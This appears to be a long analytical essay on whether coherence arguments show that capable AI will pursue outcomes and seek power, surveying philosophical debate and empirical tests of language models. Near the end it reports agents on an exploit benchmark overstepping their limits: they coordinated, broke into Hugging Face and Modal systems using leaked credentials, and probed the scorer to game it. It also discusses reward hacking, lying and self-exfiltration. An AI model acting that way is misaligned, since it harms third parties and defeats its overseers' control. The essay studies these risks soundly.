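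Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about systems with a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever a system's goal, no position is better than absolute power, and coming close is almost as good. But a system may still not try to seize power if its prospects are already very good or if doing so would require too great a sacrifice. The argument is less useful in a world with many powerful competitors, where no one can get near absolute power.

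### Which results apply to a bounded task

Gallow's example of a bounded task is fetching a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. A system with only this goal shouldn't stop to improve itself or gather resources, because that would delay the milk. But suppose its goal is to maximize the probability that there is milk in the fridge on Friday. The system can now take its time, and a second fridge, a backup generator and a guard on the door would each make success slightly more likely. Both tasks are about a quart of milk, but the system benefits from gaining power only when the goal is worded the second way.

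| Result | Does it apply to a system with a bounded task? |
|---|---|
| Most goals favour more end states (Turner and colleagues, average reward) | Not if the score stops when the task ends |
| Most goals favour more possible futures (Turner and colleagues, any discount rate) | Only for futures that the task's score could distinguish |
| Bias towards more choices later (Gallow) | Only if later choices can affect the task |
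| Certain preference for more power in every direction (Tarsney) | Not if the system can already guarantee success |
| Attraction of absolute power (Tarsney) | Yes, if the system might otherwise fail and power costs little |

The designer of a bounded tool has chosen its score and can often test the tool's behavior. This makes Gallow's biases less informative, because they are odds for a system whose desires we don't know. Turner and colleagues' theorems hold even for a known goal, but they count reshufflings of that goal, so they don't determine what a system with the goal itself will do. Tarsney's two results in the table hold for any goal that ranks some outcomes above others, so they still apply when the designer knows the score.

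The scope premise is false as a general claim, because a chess engine maximises an outcome without acting beyond the board. The premise is much more plausible for a driverless car that can spend money, models the people around it, plans weeks ahead and always gains from being a little more certain of success.

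## Checking what would make a system more coherent over time

Most software is nothing like a driverless car that can spend money and plan weeks ahead. The pressure premise is that training, self-correction or competition will make capable systems more like such a car. But a pressure that makes a system consistent may not give it preferences about outcomes.

### Conflicts inside a system

In 2021, Grace argued that inconsistency itself pushes systems towards agency. Shah had shown that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and many readers took this to mean that coherence arguments predict nothing. Grace objected that coherence could make some behaviours much more likely than others without ruling any out, which would be enough for a prediction. She also argued that a system may be inconsistent inside even if an observer can describe it as consistent.

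She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting there together. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. A passer-by can't tell the cars apart, but the first will probably stay where it is, while the second will drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Her example of an AI is Assistant-Bot, which agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at first, and can't go to the classes the extra money was for. If Assistant-Bot just likes agreeing to things, it has made no mistake. But if it wants both a better membership and more money for its user, and weighs the two differently in each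 comparison, it is wasting money it wants the user to have, which gives it a reason to change.

Grace guesses that a system that resolves such a conflict usually ends up much as it was, only less conflicted. For example, a system that will buy or sell a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls might buy one for fifteen and sell it for ten, losing five blue balls each time. It can stop the losses by valuing a red ball at twelve blue balls. It could also stop them by losing interest in balls and wanting to ride a dolphin, but few repairs would have that result. For the same reason, Grace thinks repairs will rarely produce anything like Shah's twitching robot.

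She adds that consistent systems waste less effort. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans, for example, will spend much of its time introducing and then reversing policies. If fixing a system's inconsistencies removes this kind of waste and keeps its aims, the system will pursue those aims more forcefully.

This makes a system better at what it already does, which may not involve acting as an agent. For example, a route planner might have one preference for telling each driver the fastest route and another for keeping the motorway clear, and weigh them differently from one query to the next. Its engineers could resolve the conflict in favour of a clear motorway, which would make the planner mislead drivers systematically, or in favour of accurate answers, which would make it more of a tool than before. Grace's argument gives no reason to expect the first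 repair rather than the second.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. People still make the choices that Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years in which evolution and culture could have corrected them. She doesn't consider this strong evidence that the force is weak, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took our ancestors that long, and because some inconsistency, such as hypocrisy, may have been useful to social animals.

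Some odd preferences create no conflict inside the system. A shopping assistant that values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and less on other days is consistent. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a ball and the assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money. This gives the owner, but not the assistant, a reason to change the assistant. Grace expected pressure from a system's makers and from competition to work much like pressure from within the system, but she hadn't thought those cases through.

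### From weak goals to strong ones

Shah replied in the comments that he had been attacking a different argument, that anything intelligent enough must have goals. Grace suggested separating systems that weakly have goals from those that strongly have them. Shah agreed that her argument makes sense as an account of how a system gets from weak goals to strong ones, though he didn't know how large the effect would be. Grace thought the force probably doesn't exist in a system with no goals, and that nobody knows whether it becomes substantial as soon as a system has slight ones.

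Two robots that twitch in the same way can differ in whether anything would make them more coherent over time. One twitches because it has urges towards several outcomes and keeps switching between them. It might settle on one outcome and become an agent. The other twitches at random and has no conflicting urges to resolve.

Shah thought it reasonable, on balance, to assume that a superintelligent AI would care about something. He objected to deriving this from principles of rationality, because whether a system cares about anything seems to depend on how people build it. A superintelligent expert system (a program that applies a large store of rules) might not care about anything. He also found it questionable at best whether GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cared about anything.

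Ngo made a more basic objection in the comments on Grace's post. Grace had answered Shah by appealing to a system's real, internal preferences, but when she tried to define these, she described a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes, which again defines them by behaviour. Ngo thought nobody knew what it meant for a real machine to say that systems with weak goals have reason to become expected utility maximisers, though he didn't think the claim was false.

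He compared utility to the health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about such games, for instance that more points are always better. But it would be odd to conclude that a real person should try to have more health points. Health is real, and people do die if they suffer enough damage, but no single number in the body works like the points in the game.

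Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used the same comparison to defend utilities. He argued that if someone proved that doctors would do best by using health points to choose which patients to treat first, with everyone losing five points for a bullet in the thigh, that would be a great advance in medicine even if nobody could define damage. Ngo agreed that health points would then help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists. But he said that an engineer who tried to design the artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism, and he thought people who design AI around utilities make a similar mistake. Another commenter, Adam Shimi, hoped to save the idea by restricting which utility functions count. Ngo was doubtful, because early AI researchers had tried to translate concepts into formal mathematics and had failed badly.

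Ngo's objection is a serious problem for predictions of how a neural network would reform its own preferences. It matters less when people make the corrections, because they can notice a loss without a theory of the machine's preferences, as when Assistant-Bot's user sees the extra dollar on the bill.

### What exploitation costs and what it costs to prevent

Outsiders could also push a system towards consistency by taking its money whenever it contradicts itself. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, examines how far this would go. He accepts that developers will work hard to make AI competent and will abandon weaker systems, and he expects AI to help improve AI. All this should make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but he doubts that it will make them immune.

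Company boards show that an organisation can do well with an exploitable way of making decisions. Suppose three directors are voting on where to open a shop. Alice ranks the sites Leeds, York, Hull. Bob ranks them York, Hull, Leeds, and Carol ranks them Hull, Leeds, York. A majority then prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds, so a landlord who owned all three sites could in theory keep charging the board to switch from one to the next. Companies face ruthless competition, yet their boards still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that the losses are small in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh them.

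Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. Someone who notices finer differences between options has more preferences to keep consistent, so greater intelligence might make consistency harder. He offers these points only as reasons for doubt.

An inconsistency in a system's preferences does no harm until something triggers it. Someone who wants to exploit it has to know about it and have the right goods to offer. Consistency also offers little protection against most of the ways people take advantage of each other. Fraud, trading on better information, and military threats can all work against someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

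Suppose an inconsistency costs a trading system a dollar once in every 1,000 decisions, and the system could catch it by spending a cent on computing for each decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the checks would cost ten dollars and save one. The system would therefore make more money by leaving the flaw alone. Checking would pay only if the flaw came up more than once in 100 decisions, or if it cost more than ten dollars each time.

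If a rival discovers the flaw and triggers it on every trade, the system loses a dollar per decision instead of a tenth of a cent. But the system could stop trading with that rival. As one of Grace's commenters pointed out, an easy workaround for one kind of loss reduces the pressure to become coherent in general.

Whether a permanent repair is worthwhile also depends on how many decisions the system makes. If engineers can remove the flaw for $50, the repair pays for itself after 50,000 decisions. A system that makes 100 decisions a week would take more than nine years to reach that number, while one that makes a million a day would take little over an hour. We should therefore expect heavily used systems to lose the flaws that are common and easy to fix, and to keep many of the others.

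Full consistency also takes too much computation for any computer that distinguishes finely enough between states of the world. Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, because a system could use a coarser picture of the world or only approximate an expected utility maximiser. But a trader with a coarser picture misses some good trades, and a system might earn more by learning about the stock market than by working on its consistency.

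An AI with circular preferences may also have a reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it has to change one of these preferences to make its successor consistent. Suppose it makes the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

The threat of exploitation also doesn't support every axiom equally. A system that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% or 0.01% risk. It gets a lower risk for its penny each time, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. An AI that gave infinite weight to the disaster would have no reason to behave differently.

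Bales thinks a weaker claim still holds, that AI will become less exploitable, especially in situations that come up often and where someone is likely to exploit it. This is plausible, but it is only about consistency. A trading system needs to keep money to continue trading, which is also a reason for it to have preferences about its bank balance. A planner that only displays routes has no money to lose, and the threat of exploitation is no reason for it to have preferences about when drivers arrive.

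### Whether a system would remove its own limits

One commenter on Shah's post thought that if a system had even a few goals, its goal-directed part would remove the other parts, and the whole system would then maximise expected utility. Byrnes (2025) writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that a similar argument is probably wrong, or at least overstated. He strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some preferences about outcomes, but he thinks it could also have other preferences, for instance about what happens on the way to the outcome.

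A driverless car might have one preference for reaching Paris by Friday and another for never exceeding the speed limit. It ranks arriving on time without speeding first, arriving late without speeding second, and speeding last. If it could rewrite its own code, deleting the preference against speeding would make it more likely to arrive on time. But it would decide whether to do this using its current preferences, and by those, becoming a car that speeds is the worst result. It would delete the preference against speeding only if the preference for reaching Paris alone determined how it rewrote its code.

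Byrnes thinks people mistakenly treat "optimization pressure" as an outside force acting on a superintelligence, when the AI itself does the optimising and optimises for whatever it wants. He also objects to picturing an AI that grudgingly follows rules while looking for loopholes. A woman who sincerely wants to be a good friend doesn't look for ways to avoid being one, and she may use all her intelligence to be a good friend.

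A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* answered that an AI can find loopholes without any grudge. An AI that doesn't want to commit murder may still build a successor that doesn't mind committing it, because its preference is only about its own conduct. If it instead wanted more people to live, it would build successors that want the same. The commenter compared the preference against committing murder to disgust at picking up insects, which you may be happy to keep while finding someone else to pick them up. Similarly, the car could put its passenger into a hired car that ignores speed limits and still satisfy its own preference about speeding.

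Byrnes replied that a preference can cover a whole period without being about the system's own conduct. If an AI wants him to have power in the distant future, its best plan might be to lock him up, seize power and hand it over later. If it wants him to have power continuously, that plan fails, and the AI has a reason to build successors that want the same. He also suggested that our ordinary idea of responsibility covers delegation, since someone who builds a robot to murder you is not a good friend. He wasn't sure this idea would hold up under enough philosophical scrutiny. If it does, a car that felt responsible for how its passenger travelled wouldn't hire the speeding car.

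The same commenter accused Byrnes of attacking a straw man by writing that Yudkowsky seems to expect superintelligent AI, by default, to care only about outcomes. The commenter could find no place where Yudkowsky had written this. Byrnes then added a note inviting readers to take his question as why *anyone* might expect such an AI. The commenter also uses "consequentialist" more broadly than Byrnes does, and would call even the preference for continuous power consequentialist.

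How a system corrects itself depends on what it already prefers. It will remove a limit it regards as an obstacle, or get around one that applies only to its own actions.

### What training rewards

In a comment on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky argued that *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding it, will penalise strategies that go round in circles in nearly any environment that grades later outcomes. Evolution does the same to living things, which is why most animals behave as though they had ranked desires. He therefore considered it irrelevant that a system might simply prefer going in circles.

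Byrnes answered that the argument has two parts. The first is a reason why outcomes matter to the system, and the second is the claim that such a system, if highly competent, will behave in the dangerous ways people fear. Yudkowsky's comment supplies the first part by pointing to how developers train AI. Byrnes thought this was a perfectly good argument, but it is a prediction about developers and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

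The exchange is much more recent than Shah's 2018 post. Byrnes mentions *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check. In June 2025 he said that the models of a year earlier predated this method, so he almost certainly wrote the comment in mid-2024 or later.

Another commenter objected that "coherence arguments" had always referred to a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's. Byrnes thought that people had consistently used the term for the second part alone. Whichever usage is right, if the first part depends on how developers train AI, then so does the conclusion.

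Whether the planner learns to mislead drivers can depend on what engineers reward. Suppose 1,000 drivers are going home, and the trip takes each of them 45 minutes if they all use the motorway. If 200 of them take the back lanes instead, those 200 need 60 minutes, the other 800 need 30, and the average falls to 36. Engineers who reward the planner for a low average travel time therefore reward it for falsely telling 200 drivers that the lanes are quicker. They would mark those 200 answers wrong if they instead rewarded it for showing each driver the fastest available route.

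Both kinds of training would penalise a planner that ranked three routes in a circle, so both would make it more consistent. Only the first would reward it for misleading people to manage traffic. Yudkowsky specified environments that grade later outcomes, and he is right that circular rankings lead to worse results there. But the choice to grade outcomes is what pushes the planner towards preferences about outcomes.

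A defender of the premise could reply that developers want AI that can do many different things, and that programs this versatile will tend to be coherent in general. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that doing anything impressive already takes some coherence. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to plan well. But Ngo has suggested that a system could make effective plans that aim for some property of the plan itself, such as deference to the user, or could state a plan for reaching a goal without carrying it out.

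#### Selection by a market

Byrnes also gave an example in which coherence fails: a play stock market for a class of badly behaved teenagers who don't care about ending the lesson with the most play money, but would love to see the share price hit 69 or 666. These students would leave easy profits everywhere. Another commenter replied that they would soon run out of money, and that players with coherent strategies would then dominate the trading. On this view, a market tends to become more coherent even if nobody in it wants to be coherent.

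The reply is correct about markets in which losses add up. If a student starts with $1,000 and repeatedly buys five shares at $69 and sells them back at $50, she loses $95 each round. After seven rounds she has $335, which is too little to buy five more. But if the teacher gives everyone a fresh $1,000 before each round, she never runs out. The market also needs at least one player who wants the money. Byrnes answered that an example that assumes profit-seekers can't settle whether AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes, which is the question in dispute.

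Competition between AI systems raises the same issue on a larger scale. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers the argument that AIs which care only about outcomes will outcompete those with mixed preferences. He finds it weak because he expects a single superintelligence to gain control before that could happen. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann didn't care only about outcomes, but an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of von Neumann could prevent any rival from ever appearing. If he is right, the pressure to care only about outcomes is weaker than people think, but this doesn't support the hope for tool AI, because the winner in his scenario is an extremely powerful agent.

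#### Training that rewards success

Another argument is that training favours models that earn a lot of reward, and the model that earns the most may be one that pursues only reward, by any means. If so, real models would become more like it as training methods improve.

Byrnes thinks this is a real danger for AI whose rewards depend only on its behaviour and the results, as is normal practice. But he believes human brains develop compassion and respect for norms through a different kind of reward. If he is right, developers may be able to train AI that way too, but the science is undeveloped and is one of his own research problems.

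Language models complicate the argument because they start by imitating people. Byrnes illustrates this with partly invented figures for a model's chance of producing a difficult proof. The chance is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training and 0.1% after the model has learned to predict human text. Training on people's ratings raises it to 1%, and training with verifiable rewards raises it to 30%. On these figures, imitation improves the chance by a factor of 10⁴⁷ and all the later training by a factor of 300. He concludes that today's models mostly do what a person would do in a similar situation. People who are being nice usually aren't waiting for an opportunity to betray someone, and he thinks the models have largely inherited this.

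Rewarding success could erode this inheritance. In Byrnes's account, training on people's ratings favours nice behaviour, whether the niceness is real or lasts only until a better opportunity comes along. Verifiable rewards then favour whatever gets the task done, including lying and cheating where the checks are poor. He cites users' reports that newer reasoning models did more of both. Better checks would help, but he doubts they can remove the problem, because an AI could probably do any task better by secretly sending out a copy of itself to gather resources.

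These are one researcher's estimates, and we can't use the invented percentages to predict how fast the change would happen. The mechanism is still plausible. It requires developers to keep rewarding results on long tasks, with checks that a model can get around, but the system doesn't have to notice any inconsistency in its preferences. Byrnes warned in 2025 that his own description of language models as imitators might stop being true if developers trained them this way on a much larger scale.

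## Testing real systems for consistent preferences and goals

Researchers can test whether training has made AI systems consistent and whether it has given them goals, but these need separate tests because a system can have either property without the other. A route planner that ranked routes alphabetically would never contradict itself, but its rankings would not help anyone get home sooner. A driverless car might contradict itself about which hotel its passenger would like and still find a way around every closed road to Paris.

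### Consistent answers and the chance baseline

To measure consistency, researchers ask a system to choose between many pairs of options and count how often its choices form a cycle, such as choosing an apple over an orange, the orange over a plum, and the plum over the apple. If the system chose at random, there would be 2³ = 8 equally likely sets of answers for these three pairs. Two of the sets are cycles, one in each direction, so random choices produce a cycle in one of every four triples on average.

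In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question offered two events and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The team asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Cycles became rarer as the models became more capable, and fell below 1% of triples for the largest. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so the answers must follow some stable rule. That could be any rule that ranks the options, even the alphabetical planner's, which would produce no cycles at all.

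The team then looked for utilities that fit the answers. They assumed that a model's utility for each option varies from one answer to the next, around an average μ with variance σ². The chance that it chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted answers that the team had held back, and did so more accurately for larger models. The larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, too. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

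These results support half of the pressure premise, that more capable systems become more consistent, but they do not show why. Coherence arguments predict that systems become consistent because inconsistency leaves them worse off, yet these models were not penalized for circular answers. A larger model may be better at reproducing rankings that are common in its training text. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why larger models have similar utilities.

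The results are weaker evidence for the outcome premise, because the model had to choose which state of the world was better. A model with preferences only about its own conduct would still have to answer "A" or "B".

### Where the answers stop fitting one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same.

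The order of the options sometimes mattered. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first, but it always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models express indifference by always picking the same answer letter, and showed that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better.

But GPT-4o might instead have a preferential gap between the car and the money. The team could have checked for this by raising the offer to $3,001. Averaging over both orders produces a 50–50 split in either case, so a good fit doesn't show that the preferences are complete.

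*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests models with small improvements of this kind. A model that prefers one week's holiday to a bicycle, and two weeks' holiday to one, should also prefer two weeks' holiday to the bicycle. The researchers built 100 "ladders" of options that get better at each step, and compared every step with the same 30 statements. A coherent model should choose the option more often as it improves. The results made the researchers doubt that language models have coherent values, although a model might also fail the test because it doesn't regard the next step as an improvement. They also found signs that small models trained on the output of larger ones may be more coherent than those larger models, which would weaken the claim that consistency grows with scale.

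Newer models still do well on the original kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated it with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested the axioms separately and found transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1, where 1 means no cycles. But the models violated the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change how someone chooses between the first two. A route planner would violate this condition if it recommended the motorway over the coast road, but switched to the coast road once the back lanes were added as an option. This condition is different from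 the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

Even without cycles, a model's choices may not come from a single ranking. Suppose it chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 63% of the time. If it has one ranking and is equally unsure about every option, it should choose A over C at least 84% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this condition in every model and dataset tested. If several rankings do produce the answers, the model resembles Wentworth's committee of subagents, and the representation premise would fail for it.

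However, this condition can fail if a model is less sure about some options than others, which Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The formula gives 84% for A over B and 63% for B over C, but only 75% for A over C. The violations are therefore evidence against a single ranking with equal noise, but not necessarily against the kind of utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

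Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what someone else wants. If a woman would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, she should be willing to pay $20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, compared models' answers to questions like these and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. This matters for an assistant that shops on her behalf, but a model could estimate her preferences badly and still have consistent preferences of its own.

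Even when a model states consistent preferences, they may also have little influence on what it does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect. It also cites one study that found only moderate coherence in models' choices between actual tasks, and another that found models often behave differently from the values they report. A model's answers to a questionnaire are therefore poor evidence that it has a goal.

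### Repeated mistakes and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in a different sense. They ask whether a model that fails a task fails the same way each time. They split its error into *bias*, the part that remains when they average over many attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

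Their *error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a drive takes 60 minutes, and a planner predicts 78 minutes half the time and 82 minutes the other half. Its average prediction is 80, so its squared bias is 400, its variance is 4 and its error-incoherence is about 1%. A better planner predicts 56 minutes half the time and 66 the other half. Its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 25, so its total error is only 26, compared with 404 for the first planner, but its error-incoherence is 96%.

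Variance in a system's choices has little to do with whether it violates preference axioms. The shopper who pays for the same three swaps in every round has circular preferences but no variance. Conversely, a planner can toss a coin between two roads it considers equally good without violating any axiom. Suppose an examiner accepts only the coast road as correct, scoring it as 1 and the motorway as 0. The planner's squared bias and variance are then both 0.25, so half its error is variance.

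Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate. But an attempt may also get longer because it has already gone wrong.

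Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The team also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several attempts reduces the variance, but it doesn't help once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

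These findings are evidence against a strong pressure premise, the claim that greater capability reliably makes a system pursue a goal more steadily. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like a machine pursuing the wrong goal. But their main tasks had known answers and, in their view, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They warn that with such a mismatch, bias could come to dominate as models improve. For example, a planner rewarded for low average travel times could mislead drivers more reliably as it got better.

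### Whether a system uses its abilities toward a goal

To measure how goal-directed a system is, a researcher has to specify a goal it might be pursuing. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues take each level of expected utility a system could reach and find the most random, or highest-entropy, policy that reaches exactly that level. These policies range from ones that pursue the goal hard to ones that ignore it. The researchers then find the policy that best predicts the system's behaviour, and the system's score is how much better that policy predicts it than a uniform random guess does.

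Suppose a driverless car comes to a fork where one road leads to Paris and the other doesn't, and reaching Paris has a utility of 1. If the car takes the Paris road nine times in ten, the best prediction is a policy that does the same. The average gain over a random guess is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

A car that always took the Paris road would score one bit, and a car that tossed a coin would score zero. A car that always took the wrong road would also score one bit, because the range includes policies that reach the lowest utility, so a tester must also check how much utility the car gets.

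The measure addresses the gap between the representation premise and the outcome premise, because the tester can choose a utility function that depends only on outcomes. But if the tester allows any utility function, Shah's construction gives the twitching robot the highest possible score. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a restriction that might help. Xu and Rivera ask whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. So far they have tested it in toy environments.

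A system may also miss its goal because it lacks the ability, so Everitt, Shah and others compared what language models achieved with what their own abilities should have allowed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

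For example, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, the model scores 0.5 when its towers average 16 cm. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

The models couldn't observe the blocks' heights directly, but could take unlimited noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model measured a single block when that was its only task, then used the results to simulate the towers it could have built. Other tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers of similar height and carrying out the plan despite random disturbances.

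Most of the eight models didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower from the measurements it had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and may have fallen only slightly short of full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its abilities.

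This is evidence against the idea that capability automatically brings goal-direction. If that idea were true, the pressure premise would be much easier to defend. But the models may have been pursuing a goal other than the one in the prompt, which was the only goal Everitt and colleagues tested. For example, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements. Everitt and colleagues also ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the results may not hold for models trained since then to persist at long tasks.

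Looking inside a model could help separate these explanations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The researchers look for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead. An agent that heads the wrong way because it has misjudged where it is may still be acting consistently with the goal.

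### Agents that left their assigned task

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI were far more persistent than the models that didn't measure blocks a second time. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login credentials they had found on the internet and eventually ran their own code on the company's servers.

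Agents also went beyond their assigned work on other occasions. On 26 June, one gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store. On 9 July, agents took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later used it to attack Hugging Face.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that most agents wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

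The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. AI systems did the classification and METR had no time to check it carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

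The case is strong evidence that the scope premise holds for some real agents. Their task was to retrieve one piece of data from one program, but they looked for help in the wider world because it might have improved their score. The case also supports the outcome premise for these agents. They often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and one reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). A firm preference against acting outside the authorised scope would have stopped them.

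Some agents also weighed risks and benefits much as expected utility theory recommends. One had set a trap to collect information when the scorer ran. It estimated that a more ambitious version would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of making the agent fail its task, so it removed the trap. Another agent, which had directed hundreds of others, seemed to give up on Hugging Face once no agent found a link to the test, though it may have run out of its computing budget.

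Other behaviour is harder to explain if each agent was maximising its own score. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some deliberately risked failure to gather information for the group. Agents often joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful. They may have cared about the group's success, or followed patterns of teamwork learned from human text. Of the 100 agents, 25 were at least partly following an assignment, and 21 showed an interest in helping others.

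A reader of one investigator's post, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested a simpler explanation, which is that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. Under this explanation the agents are still outcome-directed, but they don't need a lasting ambition beyond the test.

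The incident also doesn't show that a drive towards consistency made them this way. Training may have rewarded earlier models for fooling automated scorers, as the theory of training pressure would predict. METR didn't investigate the causes in training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour.

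The incident looks like the opposite of the random failures Hägele and colleagues described, since hundreds of agents went wrong in the same direction. But the agents were reading each other's messages, so we can't count them as 700 independent cases. OpenAI had also launched at least tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board, perhaps because they never found it. One way to separate the agents' own goals from the group's influence would be to run the same model alone on both possible and impossible tasks. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the main model involved.

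## Judging a proposed tool design

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could run code and reach other companies' servers, and nobody had to approve their steps. Anyone who proposes a tool is claiming that a different design would prevent such behaviour. Four questions help to test that claim:

1. What does training reward?
2. What can the system act on?
3. Does the system choose its outputs for their effects?
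4. Who turns its outputs into actions?

For an ordinary route planner, the answers are reassuring. Its engineers reward it for finding the fastest route, and it can only change what is on a screen. It chooses a route because it is fast, not because of how the driver will respond to it, and the driver turns the wheel. If a carmaker connects the planner to the steering, the last answer changes because the planner now turns the wheel, even though its code is the same.

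### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's 2012 proposal was mainly about who turns outputs into actions. In his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains its calculation to the user, including the action's likely intermediate effects and which other actions scored well. In the post's example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering might come up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure every disease. An agent could carry out the first, while a tool would show both and let a person choose.

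Yudkowsky, who called this design a planning oracle, replied that a system can't find good plans without searching through possible outcomes and ranking them. An agent does the same search, so a system that doesn't act on its plans still has to do it.

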